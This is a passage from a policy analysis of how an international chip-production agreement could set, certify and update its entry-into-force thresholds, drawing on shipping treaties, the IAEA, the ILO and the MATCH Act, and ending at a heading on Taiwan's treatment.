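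A company could more easily change which state its production counts toward if the agreement assigned production by headquarters instead of by fab location. A new fab takes years and billions of dollars, but a company can move its legal headquarters in months, as the chip designer Broadcom did when it moved from Singapore to the United States in 2018. Final assembly is also fairly easy to move, which is another reason to count wafers and memory dies instead of finished packages.

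Splitting production is most useful for evading limits that apply to a single chip or building. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It later recognised that a customer could order dies just below that number and have another company combine them in one package, so it now counts the transistors in the whole package. It also treats physically connected buildings as one facility if chips move between them during production, unless the exporter can show otherwise. A treaty could avoid the building problem by counting each country's total production, with no exemption for small plants, because splitting a fab in two would not change that total.

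Under its export controls, BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is meant for a data centre unless a company it trusts confirms otherwise. A treaty could likewise presume that all the output of a fab with EUV machines is leading-edge unless its government proves that some of it is not. That would discourage under-reporting, but it would not stop a state from exaggerating its share to gain a veto.

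A reference year that ended before negotiations began would deal with both. Governments could still argue about the figures, but nobody could change that year's production by starting more wafers, idling a line or moving a plant.

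## Who would collect the figures and certify that the threshold was met?

Even with a fixed reference year, somebody has to establish how much each state produced and announce whether the ratifying states together meet the threshold. One shipping treaty came so close to its threshold that nobody could say at first whether it had been met. Another stalled partly because governments did not submit their figures.

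### The ballast water recount

Ships take on ballast water for stability and often release it far away, along with whatever lives in it. The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 requires ships to treat the water before releasing it. The convention was to enter into force twelve months after ratification by at least 30 states that together held 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage.

Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified in November 2015, bringing the number of states to 47. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, announced that Indonesia's fleet would take the total past 35 percent, subject to verification, according to The Maritime Executive's *More Signatories Still Needed For BWM Convention* (2016).

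The tonnage figures came from a private data firm, IHS Maritime & Trade. According to IMO (2015), the firm normally supplied two sets a year. The IMO used the December set for treaties and the June set to calculate its members' dues. Governments reported their own fleets to the firm for the June set and had until the end of October to confirm the numbers. The IMO's deadlines for setting the dues were so tight that the firm could not always verify the reports.

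The ratifying states appeared to have narrowly passed the threshold in the June figures, released on 16 December. Industry sources told Seatrade Maritime (2015) that the margin might be as small as 0.02 or 0.03 percent. But some figures were unverified, and some ratifying states had gained ships between June and November while others had lost them. The agency's Secretary-General, Koji Sekimizu, therefore asked for a complete check of the fleets as they stood when the three states ratified.

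In January 2016, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* (2016) put the total at 34.56 percent "at most", with up to three weeks of checking left. The final figure was 34.35 percent, based on fleets at 31 December 2015, as ECO Magazine's *IMO* reported. The first estimate was too high by almost 0.7 percentage points, more than 20 times the margin by which the convention had seemed to pass. Some of that gap may reflect ships that actually changed flag.

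Finland's ratification on 8 September 2016 met the threshold. It brought the total to 35.1441 percent and the number of parties to 52, according to IMO (2016), and the convention entered into force a year later. The total exceeded the threshold by 0.14 percentage points, only about a fifth of the earlier discrepancy, so reporting it to four decimal places probably gave a false impression of precision.

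The recount itself did not delay anything, because the twelve months would have run from the November ratifications if the total had been confirmed. A waiting period of 90 days, as in the earlier sample clauses, would leave much less time to resolve a doubtful count.

### Hazardous cargo and the missing reports

The Hazardous and Noxious Substances Convention of 1996 had a more basic problem. It creates a fund to compensate victims of accidents with chemicals and other dangerous cargo at sea. Companies that receive such cargo pay into the fund, so when the convention takes effect depends on how much of that cargo the ratifying states receive.

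IMO's *An Overview of the International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (2018) calls governments' failure to report these quantities "a serious obstacle". Reporting was also very burdensome because it covered a vast range of packaged goods. By April 2010 the convention had only 14 ratifications and was some way from meeting its conditions, according to UN Atlas of the Oceans' *IMO* (2010).

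Governments then rewrote the rules in IMO's *Protocol of 2010 to the International Convention on Liability and Compensation* (2010). They excluded packaged goods from the count and made reporting a condition of joining. The Secretary-General must refuse a ratification submitted without cargo data for the previous year. Each state must report by 31 May every year until the protocol takes effect, and a state that misses a report loses its status as a contracting state until it submits the missing data. IMO also issued *Guidelines 2014* (2014) to help governments report before the protocol took effect.

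To enter into force, the protocol needed twelve states, four of them with large merchant fleets, and 40 million tonnes of cargo that counts towards the fund's general account. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden brought the number of states to twelve in April 2026, and IMO's *HNS.2/Circ.17* (2026) gives their combined cargo as 27.8 million tonnes. Once every state had reported, the total was 49.5 million tonnes, according to IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026). The protocol met its conditions on 29 May 2026 and will enter into force on 29 November 2027, more than 31 years after governments adopted the original convention. Finland became the thirteenth contracting state in June, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026).

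The reporting rule worked, but it also gave every member a way to hold up the treaty. There were exactly twelve states in May. Slovakia received none of this cargo, but if it had failed to report that, it would have faced suspension and the count would presumably have fallen to eleven. Without Belgium's report, the cargo total would also have dropped to 39.8 million tonnes, just below the threshold.

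The protocol also sets its threshold in tonnes rather than as a percentage, so the IMO could apply it using reports from members alone. The ballast water test needed a figure for the whole world, including states that had not joined and had no duty to help. A chip agreement could also use an absolute threshold. The OECD's broad count of advanced logic implies a world capacity of about 41 million wafers a year. Instead of asking for 60 percent of that, the agreement could ask for ratification by states that together started 25 million wafers in the reference year. The negotiators would still need a rough world total to choose the number, but nobody would have to certify that total afterwards.

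Relying on members' own reports is riskier for chips than for cargo. Companies pay into the fund in proportion to the cargo they receive, so their governments have little reason to exaggerate the amounts, but a chip-producing state could gain a veto by exaggerating its output.

### What a depositary can decide

The IMO is a specialist agency with access to shipping data, but most depositaries lack that expertise. Article 77 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets out the general rules for treaties, gives them mainly clerical duties, such as keeping the original text, checking that documents are in proper form, and receiving and counting ratifications. The article does not mention shares of production, so the drafters of a chip agreement would have to assign the job of collecting and certifying those figures.

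Switzerland's foreign ministry similarly says that a depositary can check whether a state meets the conditions for joining a treaty, but that judgements of substance belong to the states that are parties to it (FDFA, 2023).

The UN Secretary-General, the main depositary of multilateral treaties, must verify that a treaty has met its conditions before announcing that it is in force. In practice the figures have come from somebody else. The United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) gives several examples:

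- The convention that founded the IMO, under an earlier name, needed 21 states, seven of them with fleets of at least a million gross tons. The Secretary-General asked the chairman of the new organisation's preparatory committee to confirm the tonnage before announcing the result.
- The Montreal Protocol's threshold depended on estimated consumption in 1986, but the text gave no estimate. The Secretary-General waited for confirmation based on data from the parties.
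- The 1980 cocoa agreement needed exporters with 80 percent of exports and importers with 70 percent of imports. Annexes to the agreement identified the trade that counted.

The test ban treaty used outside data in a similar way when it relied on the IAEA's reactor lists.

If a state disputes the depositary's work, Article 77 requires the depositary to notify the signatory and contracting states, or the organisation concerned. It does not specify who then decides the matter, or by when.

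A dispute of this kind arose in the 1970s over a 1930 protocol on statelessness, which needed ten ratifications or equivalent documents to enter into force. Fiji supplied the tenth in May 1973, and the Secretary-General announced that the protocol was entering into force. The government in Beijing then objected that one of the ten, from 1935, came from "the defunct Government of China" and was void. The United Nations accepted that the protocol had never met its conditions and cancelled the announcement. Estimating a state's share of wafer production is much harder than counting ten ratifications, so a chip agreement that left disputes to Article 77 would be likely to run into similar trouble.

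### What the chip data can show

The count of ships went wrong even though ships are listed in public registers, and no public register records how many wafers a fab starts processing. The next table lists the main kinds of evidence a certifier could use.

| Source | Wafers | Lithography machines | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial fab databases | Estimated capacity of each fab | Not covered | Memory capacity, with HBM not separate |
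| Industry associations | Chip sales, not wafer starts | Equipment sales by destination | Little public detail |
| Market research firms | Estimates and forecasts of capacity | Estimates of sales | Quarterly shares by company |
| Company filings | Some sales by process, rarely output by fab | ASML's sales of EUV machines | Seldom enough to calculate output |
| Customs records | Value of chips traded | Value of machines traded | Value traded, usually mixed with other memory |
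| Government surveys | Actual output, if companies must answer | Actual output and installed machines | Actual output, if companies must answer |

The fullest public count for wafers is in the OECD's *The chip landscape*, which covers 1,433 fabs, 1,326 of them in production. It combines a SEMI database from 2025 with two others from 2024 and 2023, plus the OECD's own research. Its unit, "wafer starts per month", refers to the most wafers a fab could process, not the number it started. For a treaty that counted a full year's output, it would therefore be more useful for checking the figures than for supplying them.

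The databases also differ on what each fab makes. Samsung's foundry website lists processes at 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 14 nanometres. Below 20 nanometres, SEMI's database lists Samsung at 3, 8, 9 and 11, while the database from the research firm TechInsights lists it at 3, 5, 10 and 14. SEMI records only one process for each fab, often the most advanced, which tends to overstate leading-edge capacity. The OECD also thinks Chinese capacity is probably higher than its figures show, because Chinese companies have little reason to disclose it. The OECD gives no margins of error, since many of the numbers are educated guesses.

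Only 48 fabs can make advanced logic, and the OECD found that 96 percent of them make no other type of chip. A certifier with the right to ask could check each one.

The industry once collected capacity figures itself. *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* says the US Semiconductor Industry Association's survey covered 88 percent of world capacity in the 1990s but only 57 percent after Taiwanese companies pulled out. One Taiwanese foundry worried that if it stayed, the results would reflect "a data pool of one". SemiWiki's *2022 Semiconductor Supercycle and 2023 Crash Scenario* notes that the programme ended after the figures for the last quarter of 2011.

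The foundry's worry would be just as serious under a treaty. Statisticians usually protect companies' data by publishing only national totals. But Taiwan's total for the most advanced logic chips would be almost the same as TSMC's, and the Dutch total for EUV machines would be ASML's.

ASML reports its own sales of lithography machines. The trade association SEMI reports equipment sales by the region that receives the machines and does not track suppliers' market shares, so its data are more useful for installed machines than for newly built ones.

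Installed EUV machines can also be used to test a claim about wafers:

> Most wafers a month = machines × wafers exposed per hour × hours in use ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

As an invented example, suppose a fab has ten machines that each expose 150 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, and each finished wafer needs 20 exposures. The fab could make at most 45,000 wafers a month, so a government that claimed 80,000 would need to explain the difference. This test would not work for chips that SMIC makes on immersion machines, because those machines also make older chips.

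Published estimates of HBM market share agree more closely on countries than on companies. South Korea's total is 79 percent in each of the estimates below, but the split between SK hynix and Samsung varies. For the second quarter of 2025, SemiMedia's *Samsung set to capture over 30% of HBM market share in 2025* (2025) reported Counterpoint Research's September estimate of 62 percent for SK hynix and 17 percent for Samsung. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives 64 and 15 for the same quarter. The firm may have revised its data or switched between shipments and revenue. For the third quarter, *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* (Lapedus, 2025) reported 57 and 22, and Counterpoint's later table gives 56 and 23.

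These shares are only one firm's work, and they are assigned by company headquarters, not by where the fabs are. Forecasts are even less reliable. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) significantly cut its estimate of SK hynix's HBM4 shipments for the year after production delays, so a treaty should count only what has already been produced.

Customs records come from governments, but they omit chips that stay in the country where they were made. The international customs codes are also too broad, grouping AI processors with washing machine controllers and HBM with ordinary memory. Analysts can work around some of these problems, as Bernstein did when it estimated HBM sales from South Korean exports, but a government could reasonably object to a legal finding based on such an estimate.

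Sources differ most on logic chips, where the American share was 12 percent in one of the counts given earlier and 24 percent in another, partly because their definitions differed. Even with an agreed definition, only governments can compel the fabs on their territory to hand over production records, so a certifier would need governments' reports and a way to check them.

### Who could do the certifying

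The certifier could be the depositary, a technical secretariat set up under the agreement, a panel of experts or an existing body. The United States and China have not had to take a position on this, so the last column of the table is a judgement about what each would probably accept.

| Certifier | Access to data | Independence | Acceptable to Washington and Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General as depositary | Only what others supply | High | Probably both, if the job is adding up agreed figures |
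| Technical secretariat | Good for members, if they must report | Depends on its staff and funding | Possibly both, after hard bargaining over staff |
| Expert panel | Depends on the rights the agreement gives it | Fairly high, if neither side controls it | Probably both, if each helps choose the members |
| OECD | Best of the existing bodies | Limited by its membership and funding | Washington probably, Beijing probably not |
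| World Semiconductor Council | Through its members' companies | Low, since the industry would be judging itself | Uncertain for both |

The OECD has a head start on collecting the data. In 2023 it set up the *Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network* for member countries and invited economies to share information on the market. But China is not an OECD member, and the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. State Department and the OECD Lead Efforts at Semiconductor Network Meeting* (2024) describes the network as building links between "like-minded economies" and as partly funded by the American CHIPS Act. China would have good reason to distrust the network's figures, though a panel could still use them.

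The World Semiconductor Council already brings together the industry associations of the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Europe, and the SIA credits it with cooperation on phasing out harmful chemicals. Its members could help define a wafer start, but they should not certify that the threshold was met, because the companies they represent would be subject to the agreement.

A technical secretariat would not normally exist until the agreement was in force, so it would come too late to certify that the threshold had been met. The signatories could set up a preparatory body first, as the signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did. That seems worthwhile if the agreement needs inspectors anyway, but a new body is a lot to set up just to do one count.

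An expert panel looks like the best choice. Its members could be chosen in the same way as the conciliation commission that the Vienna Convention provides for some treaty disputes. Each side appoints two people, only one of whom may be its own national, and the four choose a chairman. If they cannot agree within 60 days, the UN Secretary-General appoints one. The commission has a year to report, and its conclusions are not binding. A chip panel would need to be faster, and its findings would have to be final.

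Secrecy is the harder problem, because detailed records of SMIC's output would help American officials enforce export controls, and records of TSMC's would interest its Chinese competitors. WSTS, which compiles the industry's sales statistics, handles a milder version of this problem by using outside agents who work to the standards of public accountants, so WSTS itself never receives an individual company's revenue. The panel could likewise use an accounting firm to examine fab records and publish only whether the ratifying states had reached the threshold. Chinese officials might still refuse to let foreign accountants inspect SMIC's records. The panel would then have to rely on outside estimates for China, and the agreement should state this in advance.

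### Margins and deadlines

A certification procedure could work like this:

1. Each state submits its output for the reference year with its ratification, and the depositary does not accept one without the other.
2. Once the reported total reaches the threshold, the panel checks the figures and reports within 60 days.
3. The depositary circulates the finding, and states have 90 days to object. A state that objects must let the panel examine its own figures.
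4. The panel rules on any objection within 60 days, and its ruling is final.

The 90 days match the period the UN Secretary-General allows for objections to corrections in a treaty's text. The whole procedure could take 210 days, so the waiting period before entry into force should be longer than that. A year, as in the ballast water convention, would be enough. If the year ran from the last ratification needed, a careful count would not delay entry into force.

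Drafters might also want a margin for error. If the threshold is 60 percent and the figures could be wrong by 5 points either way, it would be better to let a result between 55 and 65 trigger a closer check, and then decide on the best estimate. A total of 70 would need no such check. If the panel could certify only a total of at least 65, no state could complain that the agreement had started too early, but this would in effect raise the threshold to 65. A state would then need only a little more than 35 percent to block the agreement, instead of 40.

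Close results should be rarer for chips than for ships, because each large producer adds many percentage points at once, but they can still happen. On the OECD's broad count of logic chips, Taiwan and China together have about 56 percent, so their ratifications would pass a 55 percent threshold by much less than the likely error in the figures. Drafters can work out the totals for the most likely combinations of states and set the threshold in a gap between those totals.

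The agreement also needs a rule for figures that change later, since market researchers often revise old estimates. Under UN practice, once a treaty has met its conditions for entry into force, a state cannot postpone that entry by withdrawing its ratification. Revised figures should not postpone it either. Otherwise, a revision could reopen the question of whether the threshold was met, even though states had begun to act on the result.

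Much of this work could happen before signature. If the panel established each state's output for a past year during the negotiations, the drafters could annex a table of shares, as Kyoto's drafters did using UNFCCC figures, and the depositary would only have to add up the shares of the states that ratified. The table would reveal more about TSMC than a simple yes or no on whether the threshold was met, although rounding the figures would limit this. Governments would also argue harder over figures they could see, but they could still adjust the threshold before signing if the figures turned out to be badly wrong.

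## How can the criteria be kept up to date before the agreement is in force?

A table of production shares starts to go out of date as soon as governments sign the agreement. That would hardly matter if the agreement took effect within a year, as the Paris Agreement did. But the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty. During a delay that long, new fabs or memory makers could change which states the agreement needs.

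An agreement's institutions normally come into being only when it enters into force. Until then, no council exists to vote on a new table, and by the time one does, the entry condition has already been met. For the same reason, nobody can take a state off the test ban treaty's list.

Governments can fix an entry condition with a second treaty, as they did for hazardous cargo in 2010. But each state then has to ratify the new text, and the 2010 conditions took another sixteen years to meet. A clause in the original agreement that let somebody revise the figures would be quicker, as long as it could operate before the agreement was in force.

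### Which provisions apply early

Under Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, some provisions apply from the moment governments adopt the text. These cover how states consent to be bound, what the depositary does, the "manner or date" of entry into force, and other matters that necessarily come up before the treaty is in force. Without such a rule, the depositary would have no authority to accept the first ratification, because the clause granting that authority would have no effect until the last required ratification arrived.

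A clause for updating the entry condition is part of the manner of entry into force, so it should apply from adoption too. Other treaties have clauses that operate before entry into force. The test ban treaty is not in force, but states already meet under its entry-into-force article to discuss how to speed up ratification. Several international cocoa agreements even allowed governments to waive the entry condition. If too few exporters and importers had joined by a set date, the UN Secretary-General would call a meeting of the governments that had joined, and they could decide to bring the agreement into force among themselves. If governments can let such a meeting waive the required shares, they can also let it update them.

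The IAEA's statute is even closer to what a chip agreement would need, because governments trusted a body created before the statute entered into force to judge technical capacity. The annex that set up this body, a preparatory commission, took effect on the day the statute opened for signature in October 1956, nine months before the rest of the statute. The commission's tasks included choosing some members of the first board by deciding which states were most advanced in atomic technology.

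Article 24(4) does not cover duties such as admitting inspectors to a fab, so a body that needed to check production records before the agreement is in force would need another legal basis. That could be Article 25, which lets states apply part of a treaty provisionally, or a separate resolution of the signatories, which is how the test ban's preparatory commission began. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it treats much of it as customary law, so it would be safer for the agreement to state that the updating clause applies from adoption.

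Updating the criteria could also commit states to terms their parliaments did not approve. A parliament might approve the agreement only because a particular rival was a required party, and a later revision could drop that rival. Drafters could give every ratifying state 90 days to withdraw after a revision. That is fair to parliaments, but the agreement could lose members after each revision.

### Fixed and moving dates

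The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. Five states qualified, and because the date had already passed, no government could change its category by exploding a bomb while others were ratifying. But the date still applies, so India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, can join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

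The NPT's 1967 date determines which duties a member has and doesn't affect the treaty's entry into force, so its effects continue indefinitely. A fixed date in a condition for entry into force does less lasting harm, because it stops mattering once the agreement starts. Until then, a chip agreement based on 2025 figures would not count Japan's new fabs, however much they produced.

Fixing a cutoff date for the figures does not guarantee that they are recent. The Paris Agreement used the latest emissions figures each government had reported by its adoption in 2015. China's latest report covered 2005, so its official share of global emissions was already ten years old. A chip agreement should therefore specify which year the figures must cover.

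A moving date keeps the criteria current as the industry changes, but states that have already ratified can fall below a threshold they had met. Suppose an agreement requires 75 percent of advanced logic capacity on the OECD's broad count, and every state that makes these chips except the United States has ratified. On the 2025 figures, those states have about 76 percent, so the only condition left is a separate one on EUV machines, which the Netherlands must satisfy. If all the planned fabs open before it does, the same states will have only 71 percent, and the logic condition will no longer be met even though none of them has withdrawn or closed a fab. The United States will have gained a veto by building more fabs.

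Drafters could prevent this by fixing each state's share at its level on the day it ratifies. The shares would then come from different years, so their sum might not match the states' actual combined share. For example, Taiwan could ratify now with 45 percent and the United States later with 29 percent, for a recorded total of 74 percent, when their actual combined share by then was 69 percent.

The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, adopted in 2009, has a moving test that is less sensitive to a bad year because it counts each ratifying state's busiest year of recycling in the previous ten. The total must equal at least 3 percent of the ratifying states' own merchant fleets, so each big shipping nation that joined raised the amount of recycling the others had to supply. The convention did not take effect until June 2025.

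### What the MATCH Act does with dates

The American MATCH Act, a bill on export controls, would press countries that supply chipmaking equipment to match American restrictions on sales to China and a few other "countries of concern". If they missed a deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to their exports. As an export-control bill, it has no entry condition like the agreement's, but its drafters also had to identify supplier countries by what they make, and they changed their minds about dates.

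The bill was introduced as the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In April, Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June he proposed adding a further version to the annual defence bill, in the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

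| | As introduced | April substitute | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an advanced chip | BIS's definition, no date | BIS's definition as of 1 January 2026 | Same as April |
| Rivals' equipment compared with | The global market leader's, as of enactment | The global market leader's, no date | American and allied products, no date |
| Review of equipment and fabs | Within 60 days, then yearly | Within 90 days, then yearly for five years | Same as April, in consultation with allies |
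| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Same as April |

All three versions define an "allied supplier country" as any country that makes key chipmaking equipment and is not a country of concern. The definition sets no minimum share and doesn't require the country to be an ally. Equipment includes components, and the April text gives optics and lasers as possible examples, so Germany would probably qualify alongside the Netherlands and Japan. A 15 percent trigger for finished lithography machines would leave Germany out. But a country with one small supplier might also qualify under the broader definition. That is tolerable in an export-control law, but using the definition as a condition for the agreement's entry into force would give each such country a veto.

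The April substitute names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern. The Secretary of State can add others, but only from a list of arms-embargoed countries as published on 1 January 2026. The bill as introduced named Cuba, which the April substitute dropped.

The April text makes a static reference to BIS's chip definition. It adopts the definition as it stood on 1 January 2026, and the Act will keep that version if BIS changes it. A dynamic reference follows later changes, but leaving out the date does not reliably create one. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the US Supreme Court described a rule of interpretation under which a law that cites another by section number adopts it as it stood when the citing law was enacted. The bill as introduced cites BIS's definition by section number, so a company could argue that its reference was already static.

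International courts may instead let the meaning of a general term change over time. In 2009 the International Court of Justice decided that "commerce" in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua included carrying tourists, because the meaning of general terms in a long-lasting treaty can change. The same argument could be made about a chip agreement that said only "leading-edge". Drafters should write either "as of" a date or "as amended from time to time".

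A static reference can preserve a mistake. BIS's December 2024 definition of advanced memory lasted six weeks, and a treaty that adopted it during those weeks would still contain it. But a dynamic reference relies on somebody continuing to update the definition. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that BIS revised its chip controls every year from October 2022 but made no substantive update after December 2024. It also says the main attraction of fixing the controls in law is that no later president could relax them alone.

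In a treaty, a dynamic reference to American regulations would let the United States decide which states the agreement needed. China would be very unlikely to accept that. A reference to the OECD's database would have a milder version of the same problem.

For equipment, the drafters made the opposite change. The test in the bill as introduced is whether any country of concern made comparable equipment in high volume on the day of enactment. The April text has no date, so officials could give a different answer each year. Unlike a limit in nanometres, an undated test updates itself as the market leader improves. It also leaves a lot to judgement, because the bill does not define "high volume" or "comparable". The first yearly review has to establish how officials should apply the test.

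The choice of date matters most for etching and deposition machines, which carve and coat the wafer. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese versions are at or near the standard needed for advanced chips. Under an undated test, these machines could stop counting as key equipment once Chinese firms made enough of them, and a country that supplied no other key equipment would no longer be an allied supplier. The April text largely prevents this with a minimum list of equipment fixed in 2026. Officials can only add to that list, so the group of supplier countries is more likely to grow than to shrink.

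The June amendment introduced slightly circular definitions. It identifies key equipment partly by comparison with what allied supplier countries sell, and identifies those countries by whether they make key equipment. The fixed minimum list gives officials somewhere to start, so the circularity probably does little harm. If a treaty used the same definitions without such a list, officials could not apply it until somebody decided which definition came first.

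The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but it was close. According to ChinaTalk, it passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add it to the defence bill with two other export-control measures. The House passed its version of the defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). By November, the Speaker of the House saw growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026).

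House and Senate leaders then agreed to include all three measures in the final defence package. Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) describes Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott gave it on 3 December. Both chambers still have to pass the package. Faisal also reports that allies would have 150 days to align their controls. This is the deadline from the bill as introduced, not the one in the April version, so the final text may differ from the April version in other ways too.

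### Two bodies that decide who counts

The IAEA and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, both reserve seats on their governing bodies for states that are advanced or industrially important, and both can change which states qualify. Filling a seat has smaller consequences than a decision that could delay a treaty's entry into force, but both agencies have had to settle who applies a production test, and how often, for many decades.

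Each year the IAEA's outgoing Board of Governors designates some of the next board's members. It chooses the ten member states most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of source materials such as uranium. If any of eight regions has no state among the ten, the board adds the most advanced state from that region. The IAEA's statute does not define "most advanced". It provides no appeal process specifically for a state that loses its seat, only a general clause that sends unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice.

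For years the Board designated South Africa, a major uranium producer, as the most advanced state in Africa. In 1977 it chose Egypt instead because most governments no longer wanted to seat the apartheid regime, even though South Africa's nuclear industry had not fallen behind Egypt's. The governments had good reasons, and the vague wording made it easy to act on them. Similarly vague wording in an entry-into-force condition would let a majority drop a required party it disliked or add one to delay the agreement.

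The ILO reserves ten government seats on its Governing Body for the states "of chief industrial importance". In 1919, when there were eight such seats, the organisers of its first conference left India out. India protested that it had one of the world's largest industrial workforces. The dispute was partly about whether to measure the total size of a country's industry or its industry relative to its population. India had many factory and railway workers but far more farmers, so it did much better on the first measure. The Council of the League of Nations, which had the final decision, gave India a seat in 1922.

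India's challenge succeeded because India could appeal, but it took about three years. The present ILO constitution sets out a more careful procedure. An impartial committee considers which states qualify for a seat before the Governing Body decides, and a state can appeal the decision to the full conference of members. The decision applies while the appeal is pending, so a state cannot keep its seat just by appealing.

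The ILO also uses these ten states in an entry condition. An amendment to its constitution takes effect only when two-thirds of the members have ratified it, including five of the ten. In 1986 governments adopted an amendment that would abolish the reserved seats, and more than 35 years later it was still not in force. The ILO can update which states have the special role, but it can't end the role unless at least five of them ratify the change.

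Both organisations have found it easier to add states than to remove them. The ILO went from eight reserved seats to ten. After China joined the IAEA in 1984, governments raised the number of states counted as globally most advanced from nine to ten. Unlike a phrase such as "most advanced", a numerical trigger limits how many states can qualify, because no more than six states can each have over 15 percent of the same total.

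| | Who decides | How often | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | The outgoing Board | Every year | No special appeal |
| ILO | The Governing Body, after an impartial committee | When occasion requires | To the full conference, without suspending the decision |
| MATCH Act, April substitute | American officials | Every year for five years | None for the supplier country |

Under the MATCH Act, a supplier country can escape the American controls by adopting matching ones, but it has no formal way to dispute its status. The bill also carries over a rule that exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. Letting one country decide for the others would not work in a treaty that needs their consent.

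### Who should update a chip agreement

The signatories could update the table, which would give a vote to every major producer that had signed. But a state that signed without meaning to ratify could use its vote to make the conditions harder to meet. Letting only states that have ratified decide would avoid this, though the first to ratify might be small countries with no fabs, and they would then be setting conditions for the producers.

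A preparatory commission would have staff and could collect data, but its members would normally be the signatories, so its votes would have the same problem. The depositary could easily replace one table with another, and few would suspect it of bias. But, as with certification, it lacks the expertise to decide what the new table should contain.

These objections are mainly to giving somebody discretion. If the agreement fixes the method and only the data change, nobody needs to vote on a routine update. The expert panel proposed earlier for certifying production could calculate the new shares, and the depositary could circulate them. An invented clause might provide:

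> Every three years after the adoption of this Agreement, the panel shall recalculate the shares in Annex B by the method in Annex C, using average output over the three preceding calendar years. The new shares shall replace the old ones 90 days after the depositary circulates them, unless the conditions for entry into force have already been met.

Recounting every three years is a compromise. Under TrendForce's forecast, the American share of advanced foundry capacity grows by a little over one percentage point a year. A yearly recount would mostly pick up small changes and data errors, while a table left unchanged for ten years could be wrong by more than ten points.

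The three-year average is meant to discourage manipulation, since a state that wanted a veto would have to sustain its extra output for years. A reference year from before the negotiations would be safer, but a recount has to use newer figures.

Changing the method should be harder than changing the data. The agreement could require consent from every state that had ratified and from a large majority of the other signatories. The first requirement would protect states that had joined because of the original method, and the second would stop a few early members from rewriting it. Changes needed for technical reasons might then take too long, so the method should avoid terms that go out of date quickly. For example, it could count wafers from the two newest process generations in volume production, as judged by transistor density, instead of all wafers below a fixed number of nanometres.

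Appeals could follow the ILO's approach. A state that disputed its share could ask a second group of experts to check the calculation, and the new table would apply in the meantime. But if the disputed figure would bring the agreement into force, the depositary should wait for the ruling, because starting an agreement and later cancelling it would do more harm than a delay of a couple of months.

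The clause also has to cover ratifications made shortly before a new table arrives. If they meet the threshold under the old shares, the old table should apply, even if the panel finishes checking the total after the new table arrives. Otherwise a state could ratify in time to meet the threshold, only for the total to fall below it under the new shares.

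## How would Taiwan and the European Union be counted?

Taiwan makes most leading-edge chips, so any table of production shares must include it and specify whose ratification counts for its share. Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan as a state. The United Nations gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971 and treats Taiwan as part of China. Beijing would oppose any text that named Taiwan as a state. This is a problem for both designs, because negotiators would have to decide what to call Taiwan in a named list, or whether the word "State" includes it in a production criterion.

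The European Union raises a milder version of the same question, because it shares authority over Dutch lithography machines with the Dutch government.

### What happens to the shares

If the drafters wrote only "States", Taiwan's output would either drop out of the total or be counted as China's. The next table shows the effect on the OECD's broad count of capacity for advanced logic.

| Treatment of Taiwan's output | Taiwan | United States | China | Required by a 15% per-state trigger | Could block a 60% threshold alone |
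|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted separately | 45% | 24% | 11% | Taiwan, United States | Taiwan |
| Left out of the total | None | 44% | 20% | United States, China, perhaps South Korea | United States |
| Counted as China's | None | 24% | 56% | United States, China | China |

China meets the 15 percent trigger under both workarounds and misses it only when Taiwan is counted separately. The distortion is worse for the most advanced logic, where Taiwan has about 90 percent. If China were credited with that share, its ratification alone would meet an 85 percent threshold, but it would not give inspectors access to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Taiwan's own government licenses exports from the island, and in June 2025 it began requiring permits for sales to Huawei and SMIC, a restriction Beijing would have been very unlikely to impose.

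The IAEA's reactor tables have long included Taiwan's plants in the world total while describing them in a note as "Taiwan, China". A panel counting wafers could include Taiwan's output in its total in the same way. But the drafters would still have to decide whose ratification counted for Taiwan's wafers.

### How the test ban kept Yugoslavia off its list

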